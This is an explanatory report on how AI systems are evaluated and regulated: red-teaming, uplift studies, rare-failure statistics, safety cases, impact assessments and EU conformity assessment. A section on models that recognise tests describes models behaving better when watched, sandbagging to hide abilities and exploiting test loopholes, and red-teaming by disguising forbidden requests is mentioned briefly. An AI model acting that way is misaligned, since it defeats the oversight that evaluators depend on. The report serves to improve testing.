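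A stress test deliberately changes the conditions. For the hiring tool, a tester might put the same CV into a two-column layout, move the cut-off from rank 100 to rank 120, or look only at applicants with career gaps. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran equivalent tests on a model using 99,492 records from American hospitals. Encoding the same information differently hardly changed the model's output, but moving the decision threshold changed up to 49% of its decisions, and the model ranked patients much less accurately in some groups than in others. A stress test can prove that a system has a weakness, but it cannot rule out weaknesses under changes that nobody thought to try.

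In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave, for example by disguising a forbidden request as part of a novel. A repeatable success proves that the system can fail in that way, but doesn't show how often it will. Capability evaluations set a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, to find out what it can do. A high score shows that the model has at least that much ability, but a low score is harder to interpret because the testers may have used the model badly.

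Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people. Researchers give some participants the model, leave others without it and compare the results. If they assign people at random, the difference is a fair estimate of the model's effect on similar people doing the same tasks.

A test's result depends heavily on the choice of task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to solve hard biology problems on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared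 with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

Four participants with AI and five without it finished, so the laboratory trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the participants with AI reached the step, which suggests some benefit. Both studies used models from 2025, and today's are much stronger.

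*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 paper on how to design such studies, argues that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do rather than look for a yes-or-no answer from a significance test. This is sensible advice for a small study, but a company that has promised stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful uplift" needs a yes-or-no answer to decide whether to apply them.

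Limited field trials can show how real users use the system. They are usually the most realistic tests, but they are short and involve few users, so they mainly catch common problems. They can also miss changes that the system itself causes. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that users adapt to a system's outputs and find new uses for it after release. Once applicants tailor their CVs to the hiring tool, for example, it receives CVs that differ from those in the provider's trial.

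### Ten thousand clean results

A system that never fails in many test runs could still have a failure rate above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

Let p be the probability of failure on each trial, and assume the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

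(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a tester who ran n trials would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, and says it works for samples of more than 30.

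A chatbot that gives 10,000 acceptable answers in a row could still fail 0.03% of the time. If people use it 100 million times a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. To lower this upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure.

The limit is higher for any group that makes up a small part of the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If the hiring tool made no mistakes on 2,000 applications, the limit on its error rate would be 0.15%. But if only 60 of those applications came from people with career gaps, the limit for that group would be 5%.

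The same formula gives the chance of a false all-clear, in which a system with a known failure rate passes a test without a single failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this chance for tests of different sizes. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
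|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing test sets can detect failures that happen about once in a hundred uses, but they are nearly useless for detecting those that happen once in ten thousand.

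These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but test prompts rarely are. Testers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 10,000 prompts came in groups of 25 versions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, they would provide about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts. The limit for the chatbot would rise to roughly 100,000 failures a day.

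Published results often leave out what a reader needs for this calculation. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts to Claude 2, an early model, had produced a response worse than a refusal. But the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, so, as Kaur points out, a reader can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives more recent examples. One OpenAI result counts repeated attempts at a single task, whereas an Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 tries at each. Neither number can be used directly as n in the formula. A "0%" given without any counts is even less useful, since it might be rounded.

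### How many miles would a car have to drive?

The problem is clearest with self-driving cars, because the benchmark is well known. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. By the rule of three:

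3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. When this was calculated, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. At the same confidence level, their death rate could still have been about 200 times the human one.

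The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because the figure assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the test would almost certainly fail. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the developer changes the software during those years, the miles driven before the change are evidence about the old version.

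Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches the human injury rate. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries assumes that the two fall together. That may well be true, but a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still, very occasionally, fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at high speed.

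### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Testers can put the same question to a language model thousands of times and measure how close it comes to failing, even if the first answer is fine. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

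Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to forecast failures in much larger samples of prompts. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a particular harmful output, then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts. The method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

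Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. At 1.8, the most dangerous prompt would work about once in 60 tries. A developer could predict this from a test of 1,000 prompts in which none worked more than once in 10,000 tries.

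Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in each test. They tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most dangerous prompt, across tests of various sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

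When a forecast is accurate only to within a factor of ten, a prediction of 100 failures could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. That is still accurate enough to distinguish a failure that will happen every day from one that will probably never happen, which counting failures in a small test can't do.

It is less clear whether the pattern holds at the scale of a real product. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, while popular chatbots receive billions of messages a day. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. Even small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. One question was about making someone feel inferior because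 of their gender. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by repeated sampling, to 1.5 in 1,000, which is high enough to matter.

#### Making failures common on purpose

Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, and collected answers from this unsafe version. Then they weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

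They also used results from some requests to predict the worst risk among others, and the predictions were accurate. However, they had split the reworded requests at random, so most of the "unseen" requests were rewordings of ones already in the test. Predicting the risk from rewordings is much easier than predicting what new users will ask.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the original would, the estimate may miss that kind of failure or change sharply when one appears. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that estimates from existing methods can collapse to zero for the rarest events. A developer might easily mistake an estimate of zero for evidence that the model is safe.

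### When testers find nothing

Failing to find a capability in a model is usually weaker evidence than finding one. A tester who gets a model to write working malware, and can repeat the result, has shown that the model can do it. If the tester tries and fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have known how to bring it out.

The rule has exceptions, and Kaur works out when they apply. If an assessor wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean answers reduce the odds in favour of the higher rate nearly fourteenfold. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds by only 23%. A clean result therefore provides strong evidence about common failures but little about rare ones.

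In red-teaming, the testers' skill matters more than the number of prompts. Kaur imagines a team that can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. With a fixed list of prompts and a failure rate of one in a thousand, the same reduction would take thousands of clean answers. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model reduces the odds by only a third. Reports that give only the share of successful attacks leave out how often the team breaks acceptable models.

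A developer can check how well a testing team detects a dangerous ability by giving it a model known to have that ability. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. If the team can't find the ability in that model, its failure to find it in a new model is very weak evidence that the new model lacks it. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers find the ability in them.

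Testers probably often fail to elicit everything a model can do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. The novices were evidently not getting the best out of the models, so their results reflected their skill with AI as well as the models' knowledge of biology. People get better at using AI, so a low result from this year's novices may not hold for next year's.

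### Models that recognise a test

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A model might notice clues such as an invented company with an odd name or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. It might then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a task to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

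Evaluation awareness can make a clean result weak or worthless as evidence of safety. Kaur's imaginary team breaks 90% of unsafe models. If an unsafe model recognised half of the team's attempts and behaved well whenever it did, the team's chance of breaking it would fall to 45%. A clean result would then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by about 40%, instead of about 89%. If the model recognised nine attempts in ten, a clean result would be no evidence of safety.

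More testing doesn't solve this. Extra trials help when each is a separate chance to see a failure, but a model that recognises every test and follows the same policy in all of them will pass the thousandth as easily as the first. The rule of three would give an ever smaller upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound would apply only to behaviour during tests.

A positive control may not reveal the problem either, because the control model may be worse than the new model at recognising tests. Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but it may recognise one without its reasoning showing this. They can also make tests more like real use, as OpenAI has tried to do by simulating deployment before release.

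### Safety cases

A developer has to decide from all these results whether to release a model. It can justify the release with a safety case, which is a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument splits this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. A reviewer can find the exact step she disagrees with much more easily in a safety case than in a list of test scores.

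Suppose the main claim is that releasing a chatbot won't create an unacceptable risk of a novice making a biological weapon. The argument might have three parts:

1. Without any safeguards, the model would give a novice only limited help. The evidence is a set of capability evaluations and an uplift study.
2. The safeguards block most of the help that remains. The evidence is red-teaming.
3. The developer would notice misuse that gets past the safeguards and stop it in time. The evidence is a trial of its monitoring.

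The claim that an AI system gives only limited help is weak if it rests on testers finding nothing. A developer could accurately write that AI made "no significant difference" in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. But the same data are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success, so they can't support the claim.

The second part often relies on the mistaken assumption that the safeguards are independent, and bow-tie diagrams can lead to the same mistake. If they were independent, three safeguards that each stop 99% of attacks would let only one attack in a million through. But if an attack that gets past the first safeguard has a 50% chance of getting past each of the other two, one attack in 400 gets through.

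A more general weakness is the inference from test results to real use, which a safety case may not state. Kaur shows that clean results on test prompts put no limit on the failure rate in use unless someone can justify an assumption that connects the test to real use. The prompts in two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real messages from users. Both sets are meant to imitate deliberate attacks, so this difference doesn't make them bad tests of such attacks. But Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, so the assumption remains unchecked for deliberate attacks, where it matters most.

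The step can also fail because the developer tested the model alone. Vadlamani and colleagues stress that a deployed model is usually one part of a larger pipeline. A chatbot that can't produce a dangerous protocol from memory might find it once a customer connects it to a library of scientific papers. A safety case that doesn't mention such connections may be sound in every step and still not apply to the product people use.

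Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could shift an assessor's opinion. If a developer claimed more confidence in a safety case than all its evidence could support, a reviewer could reject it on that ground alone. Kaur isn't sure this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments, and nobody has yet worked out the calculation for uplift studies or expert judgement. Even without this calculation, when a harm is too rare for any affordable test to detect, the developer should state that clean results can't establish safety and name the other evidence it is relying on.

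## Impact assessments for people's rights

An impact assessment sets out whom an AI system will affect, whether its purpose justifies that effect, and how people can challenge the outcome. For example, a provider may be able to show that its hiring tool rarely rejects a good applicant, but the employer that buys the tool still has to decide whether software should rank people for the job at all, and what a rejected applicant can do about it. Hazard analysis mostly takes the use of a product as given and looks for ways to make it safer.

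The deployer usually has to carry out the assessment, because the results depend on how it uses the system. An employer with 60 applicants a year could read every application, so it would struggle to justify using software to screen them, whereas one with 60,000 has a better case for using the same software. But deployers often know little about the model inside the software, and many will have largely decided to use it before they start the assessment.

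### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before deploying an automated decision system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum points |
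|---|---|---|
| Project | Why the department wants to automate, and which groups it serves | 22 |
| System | What the system can do and who built it | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and keeps learning in use | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security and bias | 55 |

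The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, data checks and a way to appeal. A department deducts 15% from its raw score if it gets at least 80% of these points, and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
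| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Not required | The system |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Required | The system |
| III, high | 51–75% | Required | A person |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Required | A person |

At every level, the department must also take legal advice, test the system, monitor its outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions.

Suppose a department wants to rank applications for a training grant with something like the hiring tool, and its answers give 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, so the system is at Level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, just over 80% of the maximum, it deducts 15% from its risk score, leaving 76.5 points, or 45%. The system drops to Level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make each final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the system would have stayed at Level III, so a single point, perhaps for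 keeping better records of a consultation, could remove one of the main protections for applicants.

The deduction also depends little on which harm the safeguards address. In the fault tree for the hiring tool, each safeguard reduced a specific probability, but here a department can get the 15% deduction for audit trails and privacy measures even if the main problem is that its tool misjudges people with career gaps.

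The tool also handles missing knowledge poorly. Under its instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for a mitigation question, but for a risk question, the less a department knows about a system, the safer the system looks. The weights are debatable too. A system with the maximum 52 points for its effects on people and none elsewhere would score 31%, which counts as moderate. No real system would score like that, but the example shows how far the other questions can dilute a serious effect.

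The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, when it must publish the final results. It must then update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. This timing is sensible because the first round can influence the design and the second can correct earlier guesses. However, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department contacts and selects the peer reviewers itself, which leaves some doubt about their impartiality.

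Many systems may never reach a reviewer. One published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning system that helps officials prioritise claims. The system scored 30 points, which put it in Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or give notice. The score probably comes from an earlier version of the questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set a maximum of 126. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, a few points short of Level II.

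### Two EU assessments for the same tool

The EU has two impact assessments that could apply to a hiring tool. The older is the data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The newer is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
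|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any organisation, public or private, that decides why and how to use personal data | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
| What triggers it | A use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | The first use of most kinds of high-risk AI system |
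| When | Before the use of the data begins | Before the first use of the system, with updates when the facts change |
| Who sees it | The organisation keeps it, but the privacy regulator can ask for it | The authority that supervises the AI Act receives the results, and public bodies put a summary in an EU database |

A private employer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, because it would be evaluating people automatically and basing important decisions on the results. It would not normally need a fundamental rights impact assessment, even though the AI Act classes the tool as high-risk. A city council using the same tool would need both, and could reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights one.

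The GDPR deals more directly with whether the use is justified. An organisation must assess whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so an employer would have to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't do. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer to describe how and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It contains no separate test of necessity, so a council could complete the assessment properly without explaining why it needs to rank people at all.

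Neither assessment normally requires a regulator's approval. Under the GDPR, an organisation must consult the privacy regulator if it expects a high risk to remain after its safeguards. The regulator then has eight weeks, or up to fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can prohibit the use. But the organisation rates the remaining risk itself, so an employer that rates it "medium" does not have to consult the regulator. Under the AI Act, the deployer only has to notify the authority of its results.

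The GDPR duty has applied since 2018. The AI Act duty has not started yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for systems like the hiring tool until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley gives a date of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

### Before a platform launches a feature

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places a similar duty on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess "systemic" risks from their services, such as the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights and harm to children. They must also do an extra assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and send the European Commission a report. The DSA doesn't define "critical impact", so the platform is the first to judge whether a feature needs an extra assessment.

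#### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok launched a second app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the company had not provided a risk assessment report for the launch, and the Commission worried that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok voluntarily suspended it two days later.

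TikTok promised never to bring the programme back, and the Commission closed the case on 5 August, 105 days after it began, by making that promise legally binding. TikTok could be fined for breaking it. This was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA, and it shows how useful a duty to assess can be to a regulator. The Commission could tell within days that the report was missing, without spending years proving that the rewards had made people addicted.

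TikTok made its commitments without conceding a breach, as Silicon UK's *TikTok Withdraws Rewards Programme From EU After DSA Probe* reported, so the Commission never had to rule on what makes a feature's impact "critical". The programme had already reached users in two countries, which an assessment before launch is supposed to prevent.

#### Grok on X

The harm in the second case was much worse. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to alter photos of real people, and it produced sexualised images of them, including images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

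The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives two main questions about Grok: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding it to the platform, and whether X carried out and sent the required assessment before launching the features. The case was still open as of 3 December 2026.

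Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in the three annual risk reports X had produced. In one, X called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X treated child protection largely as a matter of checking users' ages, which doesn't help a child whose photo somebody else uploads. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in chatbot out of their assessments.

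In its report for 2026, X acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that X mostly treats the risk as coming from images that people make elsewhere and bring to the platform.

### Which American duties are in force?

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law. The law would have required impact assessments for high-risk AI systems, but it never took effect. Industry objected to the burden, and xAI, which develops Grok, sued to block enforcement. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops the assessments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains.

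From 1 January 2027, the new Colorado law will require an employer to tell applicants if it uses a tool that materially influences its decisions. If it rejects someone, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. These rights could help the woman with the career gap more than an assessment kept on file would. But they only help after the rejection and depend on her asking, whereas an assessment could have led the employer to fix the tool for everyone.

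The state's attorney general plans to focus enforcement at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect.

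California, by contrast, began requiring risk assessments on 1 January 2026, under rules announced in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a business covered by the rules must assess any new high-risk use of personal information before launching it, and has until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. Separate rules for businesses that make significant decisions with automated tools start on 1 January 2027.

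California's rules address justification in a similar way to Europe's. Their stated goal is to restrict or prohibit a use if its risks to people's privacy outweigh its benefits to those people, the business and the public, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. However, the business itself weighs the risks and benefits, and it has an obvious interest in the result. By April 2028 the business must send the state an attestation and some information about its assessments, but not the assessments themselves, as the law firm Skadden (2025) points out.

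Even this is more than other states require. Privacy laws in other states, including Virginia, Connecticut and Texas, require businesses to assess high-risk uses of data but not to certify to a regulator that they have done so, according to a legal commentary on LexBlog.

### Paperwork, or a record to hold someone to?

Critics call impact assessments a paperwork exercise in which an organisation justifies a system it already wants. There is little systematic evidence either way, because hardly anyone has measured how often organisations complete these assessments, let alone how often one changes a decision, and most of the documents stay private. Even mandatory publication can fail. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools to be published, but most of the employers that researchers checked had not posted one. In Canada, where publication is also mandatory, the Treasury Board of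 Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

The platforms' published reports give the critics some good examples. Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk in its first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram, yet the risk stayed much the same, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Scott and Jahangir note that TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but not what share of all AI-generated videos this was, so readers can't tell whether the labelling works. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, although its outside auditor had rejected its reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row.

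Defenders reply that an assessment creates a record that someone can be held accountable for. The Meta case also supports their view. Because four reports mention the same risk, it is hard for Meta to argue that it didn't know about it. Internal risk assessments become evidence in product liability cases in much the same way. If the Commission confirms its preliminary finding of 3 December 2026, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

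A regulator can act on a poor assessment as well as a missing one. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its main feed can lead users into long runs of videos about sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes this as a failure to assess risks diligently, a duty separate from the duty to reduce them.

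This defence is convincing where someone outside the organisation can read the assessment and has the power to act on it. So far the clearest case of such a duty changing a company's decision is TikTok Lite, and that required an investigation and a threat of suspension. The defence is much less convincing for a private employer's assessment of its hiring tool, because rejected applicants will probably never see the assessment, and a regulator may have no reason to ask for it until enough of them complain.

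## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. For the hiring tool, it comes before the employer's impact assessment and is narrower. The provider has to show that the tool meets the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight, but does not have to show that software should rank people at all. For most high-risk systems, the provider does this assessment itself and does not need outside approval before the first sale.

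### From legal requirement to CE marking

The AI Act follows the approach that the EU uses for toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products. Since 2008, these laws have shared a common template, the New Legislative Framework. A product reaches the market in five steps:

1. The law sets requirements in general terms. A high-risk AI system, for example, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
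2. European standards organisations write harmonised standards, which turn these requirements into technical detail. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who follows it meets the requirements it covers.
3. The manufacturer or an outside body assesses the product.
4. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, even if an outside body did the assessment.
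5. The manufacturer adds the CE marking and can then sell the product anywhere in the EU.

No authority has to approve the product first. National market surveillance authorities check products once they are on sale, and can have them withdrawn.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. The provider of the hiring tool could set its own limit on errors, but it would have to defend that limit as appropriate if an authority questioned it. If the provider had followed a standard, it could point to the standard instead.

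Manufacturers apply the CE marking themselves, and nobody else has checked many of the products that carry it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, add that the marking doesn't protect a company against product liability claims. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks whether testing and certification organisations are competent, but they write in their own name.

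The common template contains eight standard procedures, or modules, lettered A to H. In Module A, the manufacturer checks everything itself. An outside body examines a sample of the product in Module B and the manufacturer's quality assurance procedures in Module H. The Commission advises lawmakers to choose the least burdensome module that suits the type of product and its hazards.

### Internal control and notified bodies, step by step

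The AI Act has two conformity assessment procedures of its own. Annex VI covers internal control, the legal name for self-assessment. Annex VII covers assessment by a notified body, an organisation (usually private) that an EU member state has designated to carry out legally required assessments.

Both procedures cover the provider's quality management system, its documented processes for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products. They also cover the technical documentation, which describes the AI system and how the provider tested it. The comparison below uses online copies of the Act's text, *Annex VI* from artificialintelligenceact.eu and *Annex VII* from the European Commission.

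| Step | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider checks that it meets the Act's requirements | The body checks it and gives a reasoned decision |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it and decides whether the AI system complies | The body examines it, with access to training and test data where relevant |
| Design process and plans for monitoring after sale | The provider checks that they match the documentation | The body covers them as part of the quality management system |
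| Further tests | None required | The body can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's don't satisfy it |
| Result | The provider signs the declaration | The body issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons; with a certificate, the provider signs the declaration |
| Later changes | The provider decides whether a change requires a new assessment | The provider reports relevant changes and the body decides |
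| Surveillance | None | The body carries out periodic audits, can visit the premises and may test the system again |

Suppose the hiring tool's documentation shows that the tool wrongly rejected four of twenty well-qualified applicants with career gaps. Under Annex VI, the provider's own staff read this, decide whether the error rate is acceptable, and sign. They don't have to repeat the test with more applicants or send the result to anyone, but they must keep the documentation for the authorities.

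A notified body can inspect the model itself, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have failed and it has given reasons for asking. It does not have to run its own tests unless it finds the provider's inadequate, so a certificate can rest entirely on tests that the provider designed and carried out. If those tests consist of 520 trials without a failure, they give the body little evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand uses.

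If a notified body refuses a certificate because the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying, which can be expensive. The provider must also declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and taking the first certificate offered.

Before a member state designates a notified body, it must check that the body is competent and independent. The preferred evidence is accreditation, in which a public, non-profit authority assesses the body and keeps monitoring it. Each EU country has one such authority. For Annex VII, the European association of accreditation authorities recommends using the standard for organisations that certify products, because the body has to judge the AI system's documentation as well as the company's procedures. Jacobs and colleagues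 consider this part of the scheme sound, and found that bodies working under older product laws mostly have to meet suitable requirements too.

### Which systems need a notified body?

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because its use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as biometrics, education and employment. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by one of the older safety laws in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. *Article 43*, which the European Commission publishes online, sets out the conformity assessment procedure for each case.

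The starting dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a note by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Without it, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Duties start |
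|---|---|---|
| Education, employment, credit scoring and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

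In seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III, the law provides no role for notified bodies, the outside organisations that check AI systems. But in *Notification*, a page on how Germany designates these bodies, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur writes that they "must be involved" if a system is high-risk.

#### The hiring tool

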